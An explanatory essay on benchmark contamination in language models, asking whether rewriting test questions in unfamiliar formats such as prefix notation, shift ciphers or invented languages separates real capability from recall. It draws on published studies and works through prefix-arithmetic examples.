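# Do unfamiliar prompt formats make language-model evaluations more trustworthy?

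## What contamination is and what counts as an unfamiliar format

Researchers usually measure a language model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The score is the share of questions the model gets right, and it is most informative when the questions are new to the model. Often they are not, because developers train language models on text from much of the public web, where most benchmarks are also available. Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close variants in training data. It can raise a score without improving the ability tested.

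One proposed remedy is to put the questions in an unfamiliar format, meaning one that is rare in training data but leaves the problem and its answer unchanged. A common example is arithmetic with the operator first, as in + 3 4 instead of 3 + 4. Supporters argue that a model that answers correctly in such a format has probably worked out the answer. Critics reply that a model may fail only because of the notation. The strength of both arguments depends on what leaked and on what the rewriting changes.

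### How test questions reach the training data

The most direct form of contamination is a copy of the test material in the training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem is a bug report from an open-source project, and the reference answer is the fix that the project's programmers wrote. Both are public, and many model developers train on these code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to try to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce memorized material. For some of the problems, all three reproduced the original fix or repeated details of the problem text word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identifier.

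Memory of this kind can raise a model's score where skill would not. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible as stated. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly specify. In its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before its answer), the model mentioned that such a parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1. An equally good programmer who had never seen the release notes would have had little reason to include it.

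Developers try to filter such material out, mostly by searching the training text for long runs of words that also occur in a test question. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, treated a shared run of 13 words as a sign of a leak. A bug left some of the overlaps in the data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. More recent filters also let copies through. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, verbatim in one training set. The Olmo team had screened its data and was reporting scores on ZebraLogic. It has since fixed the error.

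Rewording a test question defeats a word-matching filter. GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, has a question about a woman named Janet whose ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite it so that the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and Janet "consumes three of them for her morning meal". The answer is still (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, or $18. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on paraphrases like this one, its score on the original GSM8K questions rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Training the same model on Chinese translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, raised its score on the English original from 54.8% to 80.9%. The training was deliberately excessive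 (16 passes over the test material in the MMLU runs), so these results show how much close variants can raise scores, not how much they typically do.

Later papers have studied leaks of translated benchmarks. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes a similar set-up, with two multilingual models and translated versions of three benchmarks. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that such exposure can raise English scores and go undetected by the usual methods.

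Contamination can happen without anyone intending it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after a developer deletes every original question: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads, and text that other models generated. By Yang and colleagues' count, a training set that GPT-3.5 had written contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval.

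### Practice on the same kind of problem

Suppose that no test question leaked in any wording, but that the training data held a million other school arithmetic problems. The model will score better for having trained on them, just as a pupil scores better for having done the homework, which few people would call cheating.

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as the leak of information about the answers to particular test items. This includes verbatim copies, paraphrases, and open questions that leaked in multiple-choice form. It excludes skill that a model gained from other problems of the same type, which they call "prior task understanding". Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, agree that such practice is "not a malpractice",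 but they show that it can distort comparisons between models. Among 56 models, those trained after November 2023 outperformed older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, after controlling for training compute. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on practice questions, the lead fell to about half a point on both benchmarks.

Whether practice is a problem therefore depends on what the score is meant to show. Models learn school arithmetic through practice, so practice doesn't undermine a claim that a model can do it. But a well-practiced model will look better than it is at general reasoning on unseen kinds of problem.

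The line between contamination and learning is less clear than the definitions suggest. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on newly generated variants of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the half with no variants in the training data, so training on variants of some questions had worked as practice for the rest. The score on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests a narrow skill, but the evidence is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that set before the training. Training on variants of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks a good deal like learning to program.

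Measured contamination also depends on how a duplicate is defined. The same researchers found variants of 76% of the problems in their CodeForces test set (competition programming) and of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's data. But they count a training item as a duplicate whenever learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so any beginner's tutorial on flattening lists would count as a duplicate. The 100% figure probably reflects how common such exercises are at least as much as it reflects leakage of the test.

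### New numbers, new notation, new rules

An evaluator who distrusts a benchmark can alter its questions in several ways, and discussions of "novel" or "perturbed" tests tend not to distinguish between them. The problem (3 + 4) × (10 − 2), whose answer is 56, can illustrate the differences.

| What changes | The problem becomes | Correct answer | Does a remembered 56 still score? |
|---|---|---|---|
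| The numbers | (5 + 4) × (12 − 2) | 90 | No |
| The format | × + 3 4 − 10 2 | 56 | Yes |
| A rule | (3 + 4) × (10 − 2), with every numeral in base 9 | 54 | No |

Changing the numbers in a question gives a new item in the old format. Fresh test sets do the same. For example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of questions commissioned from human writers. The model can no longer rely on memorized answers, but it still benefits just as much from practice on similar problems. Larger numbers can also make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

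Researchers call a task with a changed rule a counterfactual task. In base 9, the numeral 10 stands for nine, so the second bracket is nine minus two, which is seven, and the first bracket is also seven. Seven times seven is forty-nine, or five nines and four, which is written as 54 in base 9. The right answer is different from before even though the expression is written the same way.

A change of format, by contrast, rearranges the symbols without changing the answer. Ordinary arithmetic uses infix notation, which puts each operator between the two things it acts on, its operands. Infix needs brackets or rules of precedence. For example, (3 + 4) × (10 − 2) is 56, but without the brackets it is 41. Prefix notation writes each operator before its operands, so the example becomes × + 3 4 − 10 2. Postfix notation writes each operator after its operands, which gives 3 4 + 10 2 − ×. Neither prefix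 nor postfix needs brackets, as long as every operator takes a fixed number of operands.

In the prefix version, the opening × takes two operands. The next symbol is +, so the first operand is a sum, 3 + 4, which is 7. The second operand is 10 − 2, which is 8, and 7 × 8 is 56. The infix version requires the same arithmetic and differs only in how one works out which numbers belong to which operator.

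Re-encoding means rewriting an existing problem in another format by a fixed, reversible rule. For example, a short program can convert infix to prefix and back without losing anything. Re-encoding takes little work, and the evaluator can keep the old answer key. But as the last column of the table shows, the remembered answer is still correct, so the new format protects the test only if it stops the model from connecting the rewritten question to the one in its training data.

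Unfamiliarity is also a matter of degree. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz devised prefix notation in 1924, and the Lisp family of programming languages uses a bracketed version of it, in which the example reads (* (+ 3 4) (- 10 2)). Some Hewlett-Packard calculators use postfix. Any model trained on a large body of code has been trained on examples of both, but far fewer than of infix. Outsiders can seldom say how many fewer, because most developers do not publish their training data. A paraphrase like the one about Janet's ducks does not count as an unfamiliar format, because even with new wording it is still a word problem in plain English, which is a very familiar format.

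### Capability, recall and format cost

A model's score on a test in an unfamiliar format can reflect its capability, recall and format penalty. Capability is what a model can do on a kind of problem when nothing incidental interferes. Recall is producing an answer from memory of the question or a near copy, without working it out. Format penalty is the accuracy a model loses on problems it could otherwise solve because it misreads or mishandles the format.

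Write *c* for the share of questions a model can really solve, and *r* for the further share it gets right only through recall. If the usual format costs it nothing, its ordinary score is *c* + *r*. In the odd format it loses some share *f* to the notation and keeps whatever part of its recall survives the rewriting, say *s*. The new score is *c* − *f* + *s*, and the drop between the two scores is

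(*r* − *s*) + *f*.

If a model's score falls from 90% to 70% in a new format, recall may have contributed 20 points to the original score and the new format blocked all of it, or there may have been no recall and the notation alone lowered the score by 20 points. Any mixture of the two would produce the same pair of scores, so an evaluator cannot determine from the scores alone which explanation is right.

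In the usual format, a correct answer can come from capability or from recall, while a wrong answer fairly clearly points to a lack of ability. An unfamiliar format that blocks recall makes a correct answer stronger evidence that the model can solve the problem. It also makes a wrong answer weaker evidence that the model cannot, because the format itself may have caused the error.

Even a common format can lower a model's score if the model has had little practice with it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 56 models the questions of two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, in two layouts. In the standard layout, a model's answer is whichever option it rates the most likely continuation of the question, and the newer models had no significant lead. In the other layout, the prompt lists all four options and the model picks one, and the newer models moved well ahead. The questions and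 correct options were the same in both layouts, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. The older models apparently scored lower because they had had less practice with multiple choice. People can have the same trouble. Brown and colleagues remarked that a task can be "unfairly hard" when someone must guess the expected format without having seen an example.

Their paper also contains an early case in which leaked questions differed in format from the test questions. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun whose referent cannot be determined by grammar alone. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" refers to. The overlap check for GPT-3 flagged 45% of the examples in the Winograd test. Brown and colleagues inspected these by hand and found that 132 of the schemas were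 in the training data, but in a different format from the one used to test the model. GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the unflagged examples than on the whole test. The researchers considered the difference small and marked the result with an asterisk.

The change of layout may have kept GPT-3 from using what it had memorized, but the leak may also have helped very little in any layout. The unflagged examples may also have been slightly easier or harder than the others, a possibility that Brown and colleagues raise about their whole analysis. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required rerunning the test with the schemas laid out exactly as they had leaked.

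## The argument that an unfamiliar format makes recall unlikely

Evaluators who rewrite test questions expect a model that has memorized an answer to need something like the original question to retrieve it, while a model that can solve the problem should manage with any clear statement of it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies this reasoning to MGSM, a multilingual set of school arithmetic problems. Models sometimes gave the right answer with no written reasoning, which could mean that they calculated it silently or remembered it. Rewording the question should help to tell which, because "a memorization-based model may fail" on the new version. An unfamiliar format such as prefix notation takes the idea further, because it looks much less like the original than a paraphrase does.

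Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A model recalls an answer only when the question looks much as it did in training.
2. The new format is rare in the training data.
3. The new format leaves the problem as hard as it was.
4. The model does not translate the question back into the usual format and then recall the answer.

If all four hold, the model probably worked out any answer it gets right.

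### What a high score needs and what a low score needs

The score in the new format is *c* − *f* + *s*, where *s* is the recall that survives the rewriting. A high score is a sign of capability only if *s* is small, which the premises about wording, rarity and translation are meant to show. Equal difficulty matters here only in that the new format must not make the problem easier. If it makes the problem harder, a correct answer is stronger evidence of capability.

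To conclude from a low score that the model can't do the problems, an evaluator has to know only that *f* is small, so that the notation didn't cause the failures, which is hard to establish. Any recall that survives the change of format doesn't weaken the conclusion, since it could only have raised the score.

A made-up example shows how lopsided this is. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can solve a certain problem, and also suspects that the answer has leaked.

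| Format of the question | Chance of a correct answer if the model can solve it | Chance of a correct answer if it cannot | Chance that it can solve it, given a correct answer | Chance that it can solve it, given a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Unfamiliar, slightly harder to read | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| Unfamiliar, much harder to read | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

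In the last row, even a capable model usually fails because of the format. A correct answer is still strong evidence, but a wrong answer provides almost none, because it only lowers the estimate from 50% to 42%.

Something close to the case in that last row has happened by accident. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, gave such ciphers to OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. It scored 98.4% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and 24.6% when the prompt told it to choose a strategy first. They attributed the drop to answers in the wrong output format, so an evaluator with only the second figure would have badly underrated the model.

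Researchers draw conclusions from low scores of this type. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) uses "notation invariance" as one criterion for telling rule learning from pattern matching, and counts a large drop in accuracy on symbolic inputs as a failure. This is fair only if a model that had learned the rule would handle symbols as easily as digits.

### Does memory depend on the wording?

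The premise about wording is false in its strict form. Llama 2 gained from training on paraphrases, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only an identifier to reproduce a memorized fix. The argument has to rely on a weaker claim, that recall becomes less likely as the question gets further from what the model saw. Most of the evidence for that claim is indirect and comes from work on frequency.

Models recall common facts better than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the number of times a fact occurs in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it, both across languages and within each one. A similar pattern holds for calculation. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on a public corpus called the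 Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then had GPT-J multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 35.9% right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth. For instance, it answered 24 × 18 correctly but gave 462 for 23 × 18, when the correct answer is 414.

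A model that had learned to multiply should be no more accurate with common numbers than with rare ones, unless the common numbers are also easier to multiply by. Round numbers such as 10 and 50 are both common and easy, so some of the gap in accuracy may have nothing to do with memory.

In a variation of the same experiments that is closer to a change of format, Razeghi and colleagues replaced the operator with "#" and left GPT-J to infer the operation from the examples. With two examples, accuracy on addition fell from 88.2% to 7.8%. With sixteen, it recovered to 26.2%, but accuracy was 38.5 points higher on problems with the most common numbers than on those with the least common. The strange symbol greatly lowered accuracy but did not remove the advantage of familiar numbers, so a rewritten question can be odd in one respect and still familiar in another.

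The best-known experiment of this kind used shift ciphers. They are useful here because a shift can be common online without being simple, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and tutorials tend to use 1 or 3 (Julius Caesar's choice). Few people use a shift of 2. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 decode 100 sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts, always stating the shift and showing an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at shift 1 and 76% at shift 3, but only 2% at shift 2. It decoded at least 50% at each of the three common shifts and under 3% at every other shift.

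When GPT-4 failed, it tended to produce fluent English that had little to do with the message. At shift 12 it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-4 also did worse on an unfamiliar variant of a task other than ciphers. It put 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin, in which words end in "-ay", but only 13% into Boar Etruscan, a version the researchers made up in which words end in "-uv".

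The 2023 tests did not measure recall of particular answers, though these results are often taken to show that models recite. GPT-4 had probably never seen most of those sentences in cipher at any shift. Its practiced method for shift 3 failed to carry over to shift 2. The experiment therefore supports a related claim, that in 2023 a skill could be tied to the form in which the model had practiced it.

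The cipher tests also showed that a model can reach a correct answer by guessing likely text, without recalling the answer or fully working it out. At shift 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of scrambled, improbable ones. A model that decodes part of a message can guess the rest, even when the format is unfamiliar. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found the same weakness in GPT-4o. At shift 3, it decoded every text made of English words but only 28% of texts made of nonsense words. They suspect that it had memorized the enciphered forms of common words. But it also did much better on English at shifts 6 and 9 (80% against 40%, and 68% against 32%), where it should have memorized fewer enciphered forms, so a general tendency to produce likely text explains the results at least as well. Evaluators should therefore choose questions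 whose answers are hard to guess.

### What later reasoning models do

The gap between common and rare forms has narrowed sharply since GPT-J and the 2023 version of GPT-4. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the earlier work with a preview version of o1, the first OpenAI model to write a long chain of thought before answering. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both tasks in each pair.

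Some of the difference returned when the questions were harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It did equally well at shifts 12 and 13 when the hidden sentence was likely, but worse at shift 12 than at shift 13 when the sentence was unlikely. It also used more tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) on some of the rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but used far more tokens on the second letters.

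Chen and colleagues report similar results. Averaged over all 25 shifts, o3-mini decoded between 93.6% and 98.4% of messages with the plain step-by-step prompt, depending on its reasoning setting. GPT-4o decoded 79.5% and Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2%. The messages were single seven-letter words, which are easier than whole sentences, so these figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 2%. Even so, a shift that almost nobody uses was no longer much of an obstacle to a reasoning model, and both o1 and o3-mini are early reasoning models.

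This progress makes unusual notation a less likely cause of low scores, which supports part of the argument. But a model that reads the notation fluently can also rewrite the question in its usual form during its chain of thought and then recall the answer, which contradicts the argument's premise about translation. Only experiments that train a model on known questions and then test it on rewritten versions can directly show whether this happens.

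### How to show that a format is rare

Most training data is secret, so evaluators usually have to estimate how rare a format is from public data. For programming languages, they count public code repositories. For their ciphers, McCoy and colleagues counted shifts in C4, a public collection of web text, where a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common than a shift of 12. C4 was an imperfect stand-in, since GPT-4 did better at shifts 1 and 3 than at shift 13, which was by far the most common in C4. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had more tutorials and fewer forums than C4.

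A format can also be rare relative to the rest of a corpus and still appear in it many times. Razeghi and colleagues note that even the "rare" numbers in their study appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times. A notation that makes up one millionth of a corpus of ten trillion words still fills ten million words, which may be enough for a model to learn it.

Where the training data is public, researchers can search it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2 in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*. The only other model family they knew of with fully open, indexed data was Pythia, which scored under 5% on GSM8K. OLMo 2's accuracy on arithmetic formulas fell from 89.8% to 39.3% when they used rare versions. But they made the formulas rare by using longer numbers, decimals and binary (in which 300 becomes 100101100), all of which can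 make the calculation harder, so the drop can't be attributed to rarity. In another task, the rare version seems to have been easier. With a written chain of thought, OLMo 2 capitalized book titles correctly 26.7% of the time, but 53.1% of the time when it had to capitalize only the last word.

The surest method is to control the model's training data. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), researchers trained language models on a version of OpenWebText, a public corpus, from which they had removed text containing numbers. They confirmed that these models were much worse at predicting arithmetic problems than models trained on the full text. This method settles whether a model was exposed to such text, but it doesn't help someone evaluating a commercial model.

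Other measures use the text of the question or answer itself. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks common strings into long tokens and unusual strings into short ones, so a low number of characters per token suggests unfamiliar text. Published counts of letter pairs in English can also help identify unfamiliar invented words, since a word containing "qw" or "jx" is unlikely to have come from ordinary prose.

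### Invented languages as a test case

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to combine these measures. The title refers to the view that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. To test a strong version of this view, the researchers described fictional languages in plain English and had models write in them without seeing examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 model without instruction training, and Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. They collected 50 outputs per model for each task.

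To check for exposure, they searched eight public training corpora for 19 strings typical of their prompts and answers. Only one string appeared, in a handful of unrelated passages. They also used Infini-gram, a tool that finds what usually follows a run of text in a corpus, to test whether simple continuation would lead toward the right translations. In 11 of 12 versions of the prompts, its top prediction was not part of the correct answer. These searches provide stronger evidence about OLMo 2, whose training data was among the corpora, than about GPT-4o or Qwen3, whose data is private. But the tasks were newly invented, so the private data is unlikely to have held the answers.

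In the simplest tasks, models wrote a story either in normal English or in a language built from rare letter pairs. The prompts for the English stories also listed those pairs. For GPT-4o, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 with reasoning, rare pairs made up a median of 0.2% to 2.1% of all letter pairs in the English stories and 57% to 71% in the invented language, after the researchers had cleaned the outputs. These models therefore weren't just echoing unusual strings from the prompt. Llama used hardly any rare pairs in either condition.

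In another set of tasks, models had to add an irrelevant second verb, ending in "-qw", beside each main verb. When the prompt also specified that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, the verbs in each pair became less similar in every model, even though neighboring words ordinarily tend to be related.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. One task, translate-1, had about 15 rules. The verb ending "-qw" marked the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so copying it gave the wrong tense. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. The other task, dan-1, had about 17 rules, and its prompt and answer shared no characters, so "two" in the prompt had to become 2. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 on dan-1, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama had 0.

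Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally matched an answer key exactly, which is good evidence that it applied the rules, since neither recall nor a plausible guess would produce such a string. The zeros are much harder to interpret because, as Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge, their tests cannot distinguish a model that had no grasp of the rules from one that had trouble producing the required form.

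The researchers also found that the models did worst, roughly, on the tasks whose sample answers broke into the most tokens. Writing a story in rare letter pairs involves only one main rule, yet most of the models did worse on it than on the double-verb tasks, which have two or three. The comparison covers seven tasks, and the researchers call it exploratory. If it holds up, characters per token measures difficulty as well as rarity, and an evaluator who picks a stranger format to block recall will usually get lower accuracy because of the notation.

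### When the questions are new anyway

A more direct way to stop a model from remembering a question is to generate a new one at random. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) describe a program that does this for 44 kinds of problem, from sorting lists to Sudoku, and a solver that checks the answers. They estimate that each kind has more than 10^15 possible questions. Even if a training corpus held 10^12 questions of one kind, a question of that kind drawn at random would have at most a one in a thousand chance of being among them.

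For two kinds of problem, the paper elsewhere gives a figure of just over 10^12, which would make the bound almost useless for a corpus of that size. The count for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, includes versions with different letters for the pegs, but a model that has learned to solve the puzzle with one set of letters should have little trouble with another. Still, no real corpus is likely to hold anything like 10^12 examples of one kind of puzzle, so it is usually safe to conclude that the model hasn't seen the exact question.

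Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2025), in *MathGAP*, generate arithmetic word problems and control how many steps the solution takes and how the steps depend on each other. In a small example, Isabella has 17 apples and Lucy has 10 more. Lucy's lead over Sam equals the difference between John's 11 and Emily's 19. Sam therefore has 27 − 8, or 19. By adding facts and steps, the researchers built a set of problems on which o1 solved only 5% and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, 11%. The problems were in plain English, so odd notation can't explain the failures. (Format still mattered a little, in that moving one sentence to the front of a problem affected every model's accuracy.)

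An unfamiliar format is much less useful when the questions are fresh. For example, a model is very unlikely to have memorized that (3,718 + 5,846) × 4,927 is 47,121,828, in any notation. Rewriting the problem as × + 3718 5846 4927 can only stop the model from using some of its practiced methods, and most of them still work because the arithmetic is the same. In the formula, *r* and *s* are both zero, so any drop between the two formats equals *f*.

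Whether to test a skill in an unfamiliar format depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. Srivastava and colleagues say their method protects only against memory of exact questions, and they regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as "genuine algorithmic learning". An evaluator who agrees has no reason to put generated arithmetic problems into prefix notation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a skill carries over to a new format does have a reason, but is then studying transfer rather than guarding against contamination.

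### Rarity wears out

A format stops being rare once people start using it. After a test in an unusual notation appears online, its questions can enter the next round of training data along with discussions and solutions, and outsiders may never find out. Musawi and Lu raise this problem with benchmarks that rely on recent questions, since nobody outside a company can tell what it has trained on after its stated cutoff date. The same problem applies to unusual formats.

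Filters that match wording may miss a re-encoded test, just as they miss a paraphrase. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a filter that searches for approximate matches to stretches of the test question. If someone had posted an infix benchmark in prefix notation, this filter would find little to match.

Developers can also make a rare format common in training data, either on purpose or as a side effect of other work. The short program that re-encodes a benchmark can also re-encode a million practice problems. In one experiment in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), researchers trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and told it to write its solutions with functions such as add(x,y). They were studying how models learn to plan ahead, but the training also made operator-first arithmetic familiar to this model.

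The ciphers may no longer be unfamiliar to newer models. McCoy and colleagues put their sentences and code online in 2023, and anyone can generate more for free. o3-mini decodes nearly every message at shifts that GPT-4 failed at. Its score is consistent both with better rule-following and with practice at all 25 shifts.

An evaluator can invent a new notation for each test. Musawi and Lu suggest that even a made-up alphabet would work for a cipher, as long as the prompt explains it. But following the explanation then becomes part of the test, and a model can fail at that step.

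## Arithmetic in prefix notation

How useful prefix notation is for testing models depends on how much harder it is to read than infix and how often it appears in their training data.

### Working out × + 3 4 − 10 2

One way to evaluate a prefix expression is to read it from right to left with a stack, a pile where items are added and removed only at the top. Each number goes onto the stack. Each operator takes the top two numbers off, combines them and puts the result back.

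| Symbol read | What happens | Stack afterward, top first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 goes on | 2 |
| 10 | 10 goes on | 10, 2 |
| − | 10 and 2 come off, 10 − 2 goes on | 8 |
| 4 | 4 goes on | 4, 8 |
| 3 | 3 goes on | 3, 4, 8 |
| + | 3 and 4 come off, 3 + 4 goes on | 7, 8 |
| × | 7 and 8 come off, 7 × 8 goes on | 56 |

The number that comes off the stack first goes on the left of the operator. Reversing the two numbers would turn 10 − 2 into 2 − 10, which is −8, and make the final answer −56. Addition and multiplication give the same result in either order, so only subtraction and division expose this mistake.

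The infix version, (3 + 4) × (10 − 2), has eleven symbols, four of them brackets, while the prefix version has seven. But spaces matter more in prefix. Infix always has an operator between two numbers, whereas in + 3 4 only a space keeps the 3 and the 4 from becoming 34. The minus sign can mean subtraction, which takes two operands, or negation, which takes one, so a prefix system needs a separate symbol for each.

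Language models process text from left to right. In the prefix version, × comes first, so the model has to retain it while working out 3 + 4. In infix, the model can finish working out the 7 before it reaches ×. The difference is small here but grows with longer sums. A reader can work through 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 with a running total of 3, 6 and 10. The direct prefix equivalent, + + + 1 2 3 4, opens with three plus signs that the reader has to remember until their operands appear, and a sum of twenty numbers would open with nineteen. Grouping the sum from the other end gives + 1 + 2 + 3 4, which is easier to keep track of. Subtraction can't be regrouped this way, because 9 − 4 − 2 and − − 9 4 2 both equal 3, but − 9 − 4 2 equals 7.

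### A common notation in an uncommon role

Prefix notation is common. Lisp and related languages such as Scheme use it, and most other programming languages put a function's name before its inputs, as in add(1, 2). School mathematics does the same with sin *x* and ln *x*.

AI researchers have also used prefix notation for years. ListOps, introduced in 2018, was designed to test whether neural networks could learn to follow nested structure. It consists of nested operations on lists of digits, such as (MAX 4 (MIN 7 2) 5), whose answer is 5. Lample and Charton also wrote expressions in prefix notation when they trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to solve integrals and differential equations.

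An early comparison suggests that prefix notation isn't inherently difficult for transformers. Griffith and Kalita (2019), in *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems Automatically Using Transformer and Unambiguous Representations*, trained small transformers to turn word problems into expressions, with separate networks for each notation. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at $9 each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel, and the network must find the cost of the ride. In infix, the correct expression is (13 − 4) × 9, which gives $81, but without the brackets it gives −23. Averaged over four collections of problems, the networks got 85% right in prefix, 85% in postfix and 69% in infix.

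Griffith and Kalita had expected brackets to cause errors, and the results are consistent with that. On a collection with only addition and subtraction, where brackets matter less, the infix networks did slightly better than the prefix ones, although each test on that collection had only about 20 problems. All the networks had practiced their own notation equally, so familiarity was not a factor in the comparison. The networks were tested on writing expressions, not on reading them or calculating their values.

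A model trained on plenty of prefix code should lose little accuracy because of the notation itself, but training on test questions and their answers in prefix notation would make recall easier. For an evaluator worried about contamination, the ideal format is therefore one that the model handles fluently but that test questions rarely appear in.

Prefix arithmetic may come close to that. Lisp programs are full of expressions like (+ x 1), but *x* is a variable and the program text doesn't include the result. An exam question in prefix, followed by its answer, is presumably much rarer. Still, Lisp tutorials often show an expression with its value on the next line, so a model may well have seen that (+ 3 4) gives 7. The evaluator can also choose how closely the questions resemble real code. The expression (* (+ 3 4) (- 10 2)) is ordinary Lisp, while × + 3 4 − 10 2 is probably much less familiar,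 because it has no brackets and uses a multiplication sign that programmers seldom type.

### How well models read it

In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recover an infix expression from other ways of writing it. They generated 2,450 expressions using letters and small whole numbers, each with two to eight operators. In the main experiment, one model turned each expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols, and another tried to recover the expression from the words. A computer algebra program then checked whether the result was equivalent to the original.

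For comparison, the researchers also replaced the word problem with two exact encodings. One was the S-expression, Lisp's bracketed prefix form, in which (A + B) × C becomes (* (+ A B) C). The other was JSON, a format that websites and programs use to exchange data. The JSON version labels each part of the expression as the operator, the left operand or the right operand.

| Model | From S-expressions | From JSON | From word problems by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
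|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.8% | 63.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% | 75.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | about 88% | about 88% | 70.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model did better with Gemini's prose than with the S-expressions, even though the prose, unlike the S-expressions, sometimes described the wrong expression. It was also slightly worse than the 4-billion-parameter model at reading S-expressions. Qwen3 models with 14 billion or more parameters did not have this difficulty, and recovered 78% to 82% of even the longest expressions (eight operators) from S-expressions.

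Suau and colleagues think the mid-sized models did better with JSON because their training data contained far more of it. That is plausible, but JSON's labels also show which operand is which, an advantage that doesn't depend on exposure. Testing a rare format with equally clear labels would help separate the two explanations. The order of the symbols can't account for the gap, because the JSON version also puts the operator before both operands, and Qwen3-8B succeeded with it twice as often as with the S-expressions.

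These scores measure whether the models recovered the expressions, not whether they calculated the values, so they isolate the effect of format on performance unusually well. The expressions were also new, so the models couldn't recall them from training. Qwen3-8B failed on 62.5% of the S-expressions because it misread them or wrote them out incorrectly. An evaluator who gave that model a benchmark in Lisp notation would mostly be testing whether it could read Lisp. However, all the models had their reasoning modes off, and a model that can work through the brackets in writing may do better.

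With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B can turn prefix back into infix nearly nine times in ten, which suggests that the notation alone does little to prevent recall in a model of this size.

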